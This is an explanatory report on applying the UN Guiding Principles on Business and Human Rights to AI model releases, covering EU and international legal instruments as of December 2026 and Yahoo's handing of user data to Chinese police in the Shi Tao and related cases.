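# Human rights impact assessment of AI model releases under the UN Guiding Principles

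## What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company

A human rights impact assessment identifies and ranks the harm that a product, a market or a business decision has done, or may do, to people's rights. The standard for these assessments is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles with a short commentary on each, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They apply to every company regardless of size, sector or ownership, including frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The text is older than those models and does not mention AI, so a developer that wants to follow it before releasing a model has to apply general terms such as "product launch" and "business relationship".

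### Origin and legal force

In 2005 the UN Secretary-General appointed the political scientist John Ruggie as Special Representative on business and human rights. In 2008 Ruggie presented a framework with three pillars, called "Protect, Respect and Remedy". States have a duty to protect people from abuse by third parties, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Victims of business-related abuse need better access to remedy, through the courts or by other means. The Guiding Principles put this framework into operation. Ruggie presented them to the Human Rights Council in the final report of his mandate, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), after six years of research, consultation and road-testing. The Council endorsed them in resolution 17/4 of 16 June 2011.

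Backer (2024) quotes Ruggie's later recollection that he proposed the word "endorse" to the mandate's sponsors for the sake of legitimacy, although no UN resolution had ever used it for a text that governments had not negotiated. The Principles therefore have the Council's approval, but they are not a treaty, and no state signed or ratified them.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) have limited legal force. They expressly state that nothing in them creates new obligations under international law. Human rights treaties generally bind states, and national law determines what a company is liable for. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) classes the Principles as soft law, a standard of conduct without binding force, and says they apply to technology companies and software developers.

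The Guiding Principles are soft law, but the UN does not regard the responsibility they set out as optional. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide that the UN human rights office wrote with Ruggie, says the responsibility exists over and above local law and regardless of what the company has promised. A company that falls short may lose permits, investors or staff, and it may face a lawsuit if its conduct also breaks a national law. Binding statutes now overlap with parts of the Guiding Principles, and governments continue to build on them. On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. Yuval Shany's commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, reports that the resolution's preamble cites the Guiding Principles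 and calls for due diligence and impact assessment to help states and businesses find and address the harms of AI systems.

### The corporate principles in order

Under **Principle 11**, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm it is involved in, even where the local government fails in its own duties. **Principle 12** covers, at a minimum, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two 1966 covenants that turned the Declaration into treaty law, and the fundamental labour rights of the International Labour Organization. A company cannot consider only the rights its industry usually discusses. The commentary allows it to give more attention to the rights most at risk, but it still needs to review all of them periodically because it can affect almost any of them. For example, a company that obstructs evidence undermines the right to a fair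 trial.

**Principle 13** distinguishes three ways of being involved in a harm:

- A company *causes* a harm when its own activity brings the harm about, as when a restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race.
- A company *contributes* to a harm when its activity helps to produce the harm alongside or through somebody else, and the United Nations guide gives the example of an internet company that hands user data to a government which then prosecutes dissidents.
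- A company is *directly linked* to a harm when it has neither caused nor contributed to it, but a business partner or customer does the harm in connection with the company's operations, products or services, as when clinics use a manufacturer's scanners to select against female foetuses.

Each calls for a different response, and specialists disagree about where a developer stands when a stranger misuses its model.

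**Principle 16** calls for a public policy commitment, approved at the company's most senior level and informed by relevant expertise, that sets out what the company expects of staff and business partners. Operating procedures must also reflect the policy, which is more demanding. The commentary names staff incentives and lobbying as areas where a company's practice may contradict its policy. At an AI developer, a bonus tied to a launch date would be an obvious thing to check.

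Principles 17 to 21 describe human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company assesses its impacts, acts on the findings, tracks the results and communicates them. Under Principle 17, due diligence covers all three forms of involvement, becomes more elaborate as the possible harm becomes more severe, and should start as early as possible in a new activity. A company may include it in its ordinary risk management only if that system covers risks to rightsholders as well as risks to the company, such as lawsuits and bad press. Rightsholders are the people whose rights the company may affect, whether or not they use the product. Good due diligence can help to show that a company took every reasonable step, but it does not automatically clear the company of liability.

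**Principle 18** covers assessment, which the commentary describes as a way to understand "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". In practice, the company studies the human rights situation before it acts, identifies who may be affected, lists the relevant rights, and projects how the planned activity could harm those people. It should draw on human rights expertise and consult the people at risk directly, in a language and form they can use. If that is impossible, it should consult credible substitutes, such as independent experts and human rights defenders. The commentary also lists events that call for a new assessment, including market entry, policy change and product launch, which is the closest the text comes to a model release.

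Under **Principle 19**, a company should act on the assessment's findings. It should assign responsibility for each harm to a suitable level and function, and its decision-making, budgets and oversight should make an effective response possible. An assessment that reaches only a team with no say over the launch would not meet this principle, however good the research. The appropriate action depends on how the company is involved in the harm. A company that causes a harm should stop or prevent it. A company that contributes to a harm should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the conduct of whoever is causing the harm, to reduce what remains. A company that is only linked to a harm should use what leverage it has, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

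Under **Principle 20**, the company tracks whether its response is working, using qualitative and quantitative indicators and feedback from the people at risk. Under **Principle 21**, it communicates what it has done, and it should report formally where severe harm is possible. The report should contain enough information for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate. Principle 21 also protects "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality", which a company can use to avoid disclosure because the Guiding Principles don't assign anyone to decide what is legitimate.

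**Principle 22** covers remedy, which means making good harm that has already occurred. A company that has caused or contributed to a harm should provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. This duty does not extend to a company that is only linked to the harm, though it may choose to help. Whether a company should provide remedy therefore depends on how its involvement is classified under Principle 13.

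**Principle 23** deals with conflict between human rights and local law. A company should obey applicable law everywhere, and where that law requires conduct contrary to human rights, it should honour the principles behind those rights as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate its efforts. The United Nations guide suggests that the company establish exactly what the law requires, since the conflict may be smaller than it looked. It can also ask the authorities for clarification, challenge the demand, and learn how other companies in the country have coped. The company should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses, such as torture or prolonged arbitrary detention, as it would the risk of committing a serious crime, and consider whether it can stay in the country at all. The principle gives no formula for less severe conflicts, which internet companies have met most often.

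Principle 24 applies when a company cannot address all its human rights harms at once. The company should start with the most severe harms, judged by their scale, scope and remediability, and with those that could not be repaired if action were delayed. It should still address the remaining harms afterwards.

### Why good effects cannot offset harm

Under the commentary to Principle 11, a company may do things that promote human rights, but these do not offset a failure to respect rights in its operations. The United Nations guide states that there is "no equivalent of a carbon off-set" for harm to human rights. Absorbing a tonne of carbon dioxide in one place cancels a tonne emitted in another, but rights belong to individual people, and the person who gains is usually not the person who loses. If a chatbot gives a million people better medical information and also exposes the home address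 of a woman hiding from a violent former husband, the benefit to those people does not reduce the harm to her.

BSR, a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, applied the rule to AI in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). BSR reads the rule to mean that a company should not use the potential benefits of a generative AI system to justify refusing to address its risks. The rule still allows a company to release a product that carries risk, so the common objection that it would stop every release, since every capable model harms somebody, is mistaken. But if a filter, a delay or a narrower release would protect people at risk while keeping most of the benefit, the company cannot cite the size of the benefit as its reason for not using that measure.

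Conflicts between two rights are harder to resolve. A model that answers questions freely serves access to information but may also help someone plan an assault. BSR's method for such conflicts, which it calls counterbalancing, borrows tests from human rights law. A restriction on a right must serve a legitimate purpose, be necessary and proportionate to it, and not discriminate. A company can therefore weigh one right against another, but not against revenue or market share. Counterbalancing is still hard to distinguish from offsetting, and a company defending a launch has an incentive to present offsetting as counterbalancing. A reader can check whether the company looked for a less harmful way to achieve the same purpose.

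### Assessment, due diligence, evaluation and audit

People often use these four terms loosely, and a developer can appear to have done one when it has done another.

An impact assessment is one step within due diligence. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) divides it into seven tasks: define the scope, secure the cooperation of the teams involved, gather information, speak with people inside and outside the company, identify the impacts on each right, rank them, and recommend action. Due diligence is ongoing and also includes what the company does with the assessment's findings and recommendations. Under the United Nations guide, a single assessment is enough only if the company's operations and surroundings stay largely the same, a condition few AI products meet. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) likewise argues that an assessment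 should not be a "one-off compliance document" and should be updated after any material change in the model, its provider or its context.

Model evaluations, which test how a model behaves, can supply evidence for an impact assessment, and *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) shows how much they can contribute. The paper turns the criteria of the Guiding Principles into measurements, using the rate of bad outputs as a proxy for likelihood, a severity score as a proxy for scale, and differences in performance between social groups to help capture scope. In a trial on political journalism, five publicly available models wrote about Donald Trump's false claim, in the September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio were eating people's pets. The researchers assessed the results for two rights, access to information and freedom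 of thought.

Two limits of the method matter for model releases. First, Raman and colleagues had to choose a setting before measuring anything, because the same false sentence does different damage in a private draft and on a news site. A developer releasing a general-purpose model does not know most of the settings in which people will use it. Second, they left remediability out of the metrics because it depends on the organisation using the model, which may or may not have an editor to catch errors before publication. A developer could therefore run thousands of evaluations and still know little about which harms its users could put right.

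An audit checks a system or a company's conduct against a criterion, usually set in advance. BSR calls audits and assessments "fundamentally different" processes, but acknowledges that practitioners use the words interchangeably and that neither has a standard method in AI. Audits of algorithms tend to be statistical and narrow, like Twitter's study of its own image-cropping algorithm. An impact assessment is broader and mostly qualitative, and it starts with the open question of who might be harmed and how. A developer can pass an audit of its safety procedures even if nobody has considered who its system might harm.

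### Kinds of model release

Here, a model release means any step that gives new people access to a model. Public launches are the most visible kind, but each step below changes who may be harmed, and the steps differ in how much the developer can undo.

| Release | Who gains access | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated systems | Access, at once |
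| Hosted service | The public, through a website or app the developer runs | Access; it can also change the model or add safeguards |
| Programming interface | Downstream developers, who build their own products on the model | Access, though withdrawal also disrupts those products and their users |
| New country | People under another government, often using other languages | Access, but not data already handed to the authorities |
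| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the numerical parameters that make up the model | Almost nothing, once others hold copies |

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can stop distributing them or release a safer version, but it cannot recall copies or force anyone to update. BSR adds that developers of open-source models are less able to know how others use them and to introduce safeguards after release. These developers therefore have to do most of their diligence on the model itself before publication.

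The other kinds of release can be reversed, but this does not undo harm that has already happened. Switching off a hosted model prevents further damage through that service, but it does not free a person whom the police arrested because of its output, or retrieve a fake intimate image that strangers have already shared. Remediability concerns how far the victim can return to their earlier position, so a developer's ability to withdraw its product is weak evidence of remediability.

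### Three questions for the historical cases

A company can carry out the process that the Guiding Principles describe without protecting anyone. Three questions about each historical case below help to show whether the company's process protected people.

1. **Did the diligence come before the decision?** Principles 17 and 18 call for early assessment, before a launch or market entry where possible. Dates usually settle the matter. A study that a company commissions after the harm may help it to repair the damage, but it could not have prevented it.
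2. **Did it change the decision?** Under Principle 19 findings should lead to action, so the evidence to look for is a launch that the company delayed, narrowed, made conditional or abandoned. A study that recommends no change may be correct, but it gives an outsider little reason to think that the company would have listened to a different answer.
3. **Did the people at risk fare better?** The United Nations text gives its own objective as "tangible results for affected individuals and communities". This is the hardest of the three to answer, because it calls for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and companies seldom collect the information that would allow one.

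This report applies the method to some decisions made before the method existed. Yahoo's disclosures of user data in China and Google's launch of a censored search engine there, Google.cn, both predate 2011. Until then, there was no agreed standard for how a company should conduct human rights due diligence, and it would be unfair to fault either company for skipping steps that nobody had yet written down. But the rights themselves were already set out in the Universal Declaration of 1948 and the covenants of 1966, and both companies could have known that people in China faced prison for what they wrote. The useful question about these early cases is whether the later method would have identified the danger if it had been applied at the time.

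## Which parts of this the law requires of model developers

As of December 2026, none of the main laws or international instruments requires a developer to do all the due diligence in Principles 17 to 21 before releasing a model, though several EU laws require parts of it. Article 27 of the EU AI Act most resembles a human rights impact assessment, but it applies to certain organisations that use AI and does not take effect until December 2027. Developers have other duties under that Act and under EU law on large online services, but these cover fewer people and fewer kinds of release than the Guiding Principles do. The international instruments either address governments or are voluntary, and the UK has only a parliamentary committee's proposal.

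### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or model and place it on the EU market, from deployers, who use a system in their work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to a note by the law firm COBALT, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

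Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a deployer first uses certain high-risk systems. The high-risk uses, listed in an annex, include hiring, education, policing and border control. The duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the use may affect, the specific harms they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if a harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the national regulator. Article 27 does not require the deployer to consult the people at risk, although Principle 18 calls for this. The deployer need not publish the full assessment, but public authorities must enter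 a summary in an EU database.

Frontier developers will rarely fall into this group. A developer that used its own model to screen job applicants would be deploying a high-risk system, but Article 27 would not apply, because the company provides no public service and is neither a lender nor an insurer. A welfare agency that used the same model to decide who qualifies for benefits would have to do the assessment. Article 27 does not require the developer to write one, but the developer could find it commercially useful to do so, because the agency may rely on an earlier assessment by the provider.

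These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, the only uses Article 27 covers, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. Systems already on the market before the new date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The omnibus also made the assessment easier. A deployer may now refer to or copy the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, and the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, must produce a questionnaire template, including an automated tool.

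### What the AI Act requires of model providers

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the omnibus did not postpone them. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication for legal and compliance staff, notes that the omnibus also kept 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Office takes on its full enforcement role. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

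Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models. It requires technical documentation, information for downstream developers, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. It does not require developers to consider who might be harmed. Article 55 comes closer to requiring this for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and attack.

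The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights, and Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model as well as from its development. This is the main route by which human rights enter a frontier developer's legal duties, but the definition narrows it in three ways:

- The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A harm that a much weaker model could do equally well may not count.
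- It must be able to spread at scale. Under the Guiding Principles, a harm that ruins the lives of a few people can rank among the most severe.
- It must have a significant effect on the EU market. Violence that a model helps to spread in a country outside the EU would not obviously qualify, however many people died.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, signatories should complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market and report it to the AI Office. Four risks always go through the full process: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, when they look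 for further systemic risks. Each developer decides for itself whether a rights risk is systemic, and if it concludes that none is, it need not put any of them through the full process. Signing is voluntary, and the recitals to the omnibus state that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no legal presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

The omnibus created a more specific duty. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A developer launching an image generator therefore needs to test beforehand whether users can make it undress a real person, and whether its filters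 block obvious workarounds. For this one group of harms, the law requires roughly what Principles 18 and 19 do. The fine for a breach can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer can limit its duties towards companies that build on its systems. If a customer turns a general system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes the provider in law. The original provider must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make this change. A one-sentence ban in the terms of use can therefore relieve the developer of this duty, even if it expects some customers to ignore the ban. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the Act still exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

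### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million EU users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules.

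OpenAI must now assess and reduce the systemic risks of ChatGPT. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027. The assessment must cover fundamental rights, illegal content, elections, public security, minors and users' wellbeing, according to CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*. OpenAI must repeat it every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Independent auditors check compliance annually, and the company then publishes its assessment and the audit report without confidential material. Fines can reach 6 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

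The DSA's rules come closest to the Guiding Principles of any binding rules now in force, because they cover a broad set of rights and include duties to assess before a launch and to publish. They apply to the ChatGPT service in the EU, but not when OpenAI sells other companies access to the same model, launches it in Asia or publishes its weights. It is also unclear whether replacing the model behind ChatGPT counts as introducing a new function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission has supervised the service for some months.

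Other developers can come under the same rules through the products that contain their models. Under the omnibus, the Digital Services Act assessment is also the starting point for assessing an AI system built into a designated platform, such as a Meta chatbot inside Facebook or Instagram.

### The EU due diligence directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns parts of the Guiding Principles into duties for very large companies. An amending law, Omnibus I, narrowed it from 18 March 2026. CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus I Directive comes into force*, on a German government information site, gives the new thresholds. The directive covers EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and a net turnover above €1.5 billion, and non-EU companies with a net turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU, whatever their number of staff. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass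 national laws, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are well above the threshold. Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published* notes that the test can use a group's consolidated accounts, so Google DeepMind is covered through its parent, Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic would each qualify with EU sales of more than €1.5 billion. A company with €16 billion in worldwide revenue would reach that level if a tenth of it came from the EU. Both probably qualify at their present size, although the figures that matter will be those closer to 2029. The French developer Mistral is subject to the test for EU companies and probably isn't covered, because it employs far fewer than 5,000 people. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, probably isn't covered either, because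 free downloads generate no turnover.

The directive can also apply to a company because of its franchising or licensing agreements, as DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* explains. The agreements must give the parties a common identity and uniform business methods, as in a fast-food chain, so an ordinary licence to use a model would not count.

The directive mostly excludes harm from the use of a product. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", which runs from suppliers through to the distribution, transport and storage of a product, but not its use. A developer within the directive would have to examine the treatment of the workers who label its training data, but not what a police force does with the finished model. A lawyer could argue that a hosted model's output is part of the developer's own operations, because the developer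 runs the model. No court will settle the point until the duties apply.

Companies can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for a breach. Omnibus I removed the EU-wide rules under which victims could have sued, so whether they can sue will depend on each member state's law. The Commission still has to write guidelines, and Human Rights Watch filed a submission on them in July 2026, according to its *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026).

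### International instruments and the UK proposals

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds states that ratify it and applies to companies only through those states' national laws. These states must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, the measures should include testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. For companies that are not acting for the government, each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures.

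Developers could use HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for such assessments, before releasing a model, but no rule requires them to. The assessor first analyses the system's context to decide how much scrutiny it needs, then consults the people affected, judges each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plans how to reduce it. These criteria closely match the severity test in the Guiding Principles. The Council of Europe's *Relevant non-binding instruments* treats the Principles as the framework for companies' responsibilities over AI.

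In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance applies the OECD's standards for multinational companies to AI. It asks developers and users of AI to look for harms in advance and address them, following the same sequence of steps as the Guiding Principles. It is voluntary, but anyone with a legitimate interest can complain about a company to a national contact point, an office that governments adhering to the standards must maintain. These offices mediate and cannot impose fines. In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, welcomes the risk-based approach but criticises the guidance for failing to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. A developer using the guidance would therefore have to draw up its own list of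 harms.

The UN human rights office's 2026 report on AI does not bind companies and is mainly about the duties of states. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, it recommends that governments require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring in real use, with affected communities taking part. It also recommends publishing the assessments and banning uses whose risks can't be adequately reduced. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported that in September the head of the office, Volker Türk, announced that he would write to AI companies urging immediate steps to reduce risk.

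In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, proposes the most direct duty on developers, but its proposals have no legal force. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls for a law requiring everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system to carry out due diligence when designing, developing or deploying it. The duties would vary with each company's role and the gravity of the risk. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The committee would prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). It also wants the UK to give full effect to the Council of Europe convention, which the government has signed but not ratified. The government's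 reply was due on 14 November, but none had appeared, according to a joint letter that Open Rights Group published on 1 December (*Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026).

### The argument over mandatory assessment

Supporters of a legal duty argue that voluntary standards have not produced enough assessments. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which promotes the Guiding Principles, found that states mostly buy and deploy AI without safeguards such as impact assessments. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, concludes that legislation needs to be far more decisive. The Working Group's finding concerns public buyers, so it is only indirect evidence about developers, but it shows that even governments that endorsed an expectation dating from 2011 can fail to meet it.

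After receiving over 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions, the Joint Committee also concluded that powerful developers can too easily pass liability to deployers, who know less about the system and are less able to change it. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that UK regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block them, and that developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also lists pre-release safety evidence and statutory access to models among the gaps in UK law. Both committees make a good case that the law intervenes too late, but neither could cite a mandatory assessment that had already made a frontier model safer, because the closest legal duties are too new.

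Cost is the main argument against requiring these assessments, and it has already persuaded the EU's legislators to delay the requirement. The omnibus recitals describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and cite significantly higher implementation costs, but they give no figure. They attribute the problem to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Those are reasons to postpone a duty until companies know how to meet it rather than repeal it, and the legislators kept Article 27. Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers than for small companies, since an assessment costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

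A legal duty may also produce paperwork instead of diligence, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warned. The omnibus gives some grounds for this worry, because a deployer could meet the requirement by filling in an automated questionnaire without speaking to anyone at risk. The Joint Committee found a similar problem with automated decisions, which a "human in the loop" does not necessarily review in a meaningful way. Requiring consultation and giving a regulator power to reject poor assessments would remedy this, but would also raise the cost.

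Duplication is a difficulty for a company like OpenAI, which could have to analyse the same privacy harm in ChatGPT under data protection law, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The omnibus tries to reduce this overlap through shared sections and coordination between regulators. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes a similar effort to lessen the "double burden" of the AI Act and product safety law. But under the recitals, regulators can use information obtained under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so a company could do the work twice while each regulator sees only part of it. One thorough human rights assessment, used for all of these filings, would answer much of the objection about duplication, and a developer could do one without waiting for a new law.

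The table sets out the instruments as they stand in December 2026.

| Instrument | Who must assess | Before what event | Published? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 (from 2 December 2027) | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | First use of certain high-risk systems | Summary only, for public authorities | Generally left to national law |
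| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Placing the model on the EU market, under the Code of Practice | Summary where needed, under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, ban on intimate and child abuse imagery (since 2 December 2026) | Providers, in effect, since they must have adequate safeguards | Placing the system on the EU market | No | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
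| Digital Services Act (ChatGPT from the turn of 2026–27) | Very large platforms and search engines | New functions with a critical effect on risk, and every year | Yes, minus confidential material | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Due diligence directive (from 26 July 2029) | Companies above the size thresholds | No trigger tied to a model release | Public reporting on due diligence | 3% of worldwide turnover |
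| Council of Europe convention and HUDERIA | States that ratify decide; HUDERIA is voluntary | First use and significant changes, where appropriate | States decide | None on companies |
| OECD guidance | Companies, voluntarily | No fixed event | Encouraged | None; complaints go to mediation |
| UN human rights office report | Nobody yet; it asks states to require assessments | Throughout the system's life | Recommended | None |
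| UK Joint Committee proposals | Nobody yet; would cover the whole supply chain | Provision or deployment of high-risk systems | Transparency duties proposed | None yet; sanctions proposed |

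## When to assess, and what Yahoo's cases in China and Vietnam show

Principle 18 calls for an assessment before a product launch or market entry, but by that stage a company may already have made the choice that puts people at risk. Yahoo's email service in China is a well-documented example, because police orders and court judgments have become public. Between 2002 and 2004, Yahoo's Beijing office gave state security officers data about its users, and Chinese courts cited data from Yahoo in convicting at least four of those users.

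### The Shi Tao case

In April 2004 Shi Tao was an editor at a business newspaper in Changsha, in southern China. On the afternoon of 20 April, a deputy editor-in-chief summarised a top-secret Communist Party document for senior staff. It contained instructions to the media on preventing unrest before the fifteenth anniversary of the crackdown of 4 June 1989. The deputy editor told the staff not to take notes, but Shi did. At about 11:32 that night, alone on duty in the office, he sent his notes from his Yahoo China account to the New York editor of a website called Democracy Forum and asked the editor to publish them under the alias "198964". These details come from the trial judgment, *Changsha Intermediate People's Court's Written Judgment in the Shi Tao State Secrets Trial* (2005), in a translation by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China.

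Two days later, Yahoo's Beijing office received an order from the Beijing State Security Bureau. The *Notice of Evidence Collection* (2004) is less than a page long and does not name Shi. It cites a suspected case of "illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities" and demands the account's registration details, all login times, the matching IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) and relevant email content since 22 February. According to MacKinnon's *Shi Tao, Yahoo!, and the lessons for corporate social responsibility* (2007), staff in Beijing complied the same day.

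State security officers detained Shi that November, and on 27 April 2005 the court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The judgment lists Yahoo's data among the evidence. The data linked the newspaper's office to an IP address in use at 11:32:17 p.m. on 20 April 2004, and colleagues testified that Shi had worked the night shift. The court also had the email, a confession, and a notebook that Shi's wife had given to the authorities. The deputy editor had seen Shi writing in the meeting, so the police might have identified him without Yahoo. But Shi had used an alias to hide the source of the leak, and Yahoo's data let investigators trace it to one office within two days.

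In February 2006 Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, told Congress that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. The order, which surfaced in July 2007, contradicted this. In the Dui Hua Foundation's *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007), research manager Joshua Rosenzweig noted that Chinese authorities had often used state secrets charges to punish dissent. Congress called Callahan back that November, and he explained that a lawyer in Hong Kong had not thought the detail important enough to send headquarters a full translation. If so, the executives answerable for the Chinese business did not know what their office had received. Under Principle 19, companies should close this kind of gap by assigning responsibility at a suitable level.

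### Wang Xiaoning, Li Zhi and Jiang Lijun

Courts had already convicted three other Yahoo users before Shi sent his email. One was Wang Xiaoning, who edited an online journal that called for multi-party elections. The Dui Hua Foundation's *More Evidence Emerges on Yahoo's Role in Chinese Internet Cases* (2007) describes two police notices about Wang's accounts, dated 23 April and 14 August 2002. Both gave "suspected inciting subversion" as the reason, and Yahoo's Beijing office appears to have answered the second on the day it arrived. Police detained Wang on 1 September 2002, and a court later sentenced him to ten years. Li Zhi, a local government employee in Sichuan, received eight years in December 2003 after contacting a banned opposition party. Jiang Lijun, a heating company employee who had also advocated multi-party government, received four years in November 2003.

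MacKinnon is cautious about how far Yahoo caused Wang's arrest. Wang's wife said the government could not have sentenced her husband without Yahoo's information. The judgment cites documents that police found in Wang's home, but doesn't explain how they came to search it. The police may have connected Wang to the account through Yahoo, through a seized computer or in some other way. The record supports the narrower claim that Yahoo supplied data the prosecution used against Wang.

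### Where Yahoo kept the data

Yahoo opened its Chinese portal, including email, in September 1999. The earliest police notice in these cases dates from April 2002. By then Yahoo stored the email service's data on servers in mainland China, and the police could arrest the staff who ran the service.

Critics later said Yahoo should have refused orders in political cases. MacKinnon found no convincing evidence that local staff could have done so without serious consequences for themselves and the business. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, who investigated after a legislator complained, consulted experts in Chinese law and concluded that employees who refused would have risked arrest. Technology staff would also have had to decide which investigations were political, often with little information. If Yahoo had begun an assessment when the order arrived on 22 April 2004, it would have had few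 good options left.

Yahoo had more choice when it designed the service. Microsoft kept Hotmail's data outside China, and industry insiders told MacKinnon that it had refused Chinese requests for user data because the data was not under Chinese jurisdiction. Google also chose not to host email in China. Hosting abroad sometimes made Hotmail hard for Chinese users to reach. *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China* (Human Rights Watch, 2006) describes storing user data outside the country as the first step towards acceptable conduct there.

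Yahoo's defence was that it had to obey local law. As its co-founder Jerry Yang said in 2006, "If you want to do business there you have to comply." This is a strong defence of what the staff did at the time but a weak defence of the service's design, because Microsoft did business in China without putting its users' email within reach of the police. Principle 23 asks a company to honour human rights as far as circumstances allow, and Yahoo's design choices had helped create those circumstances.

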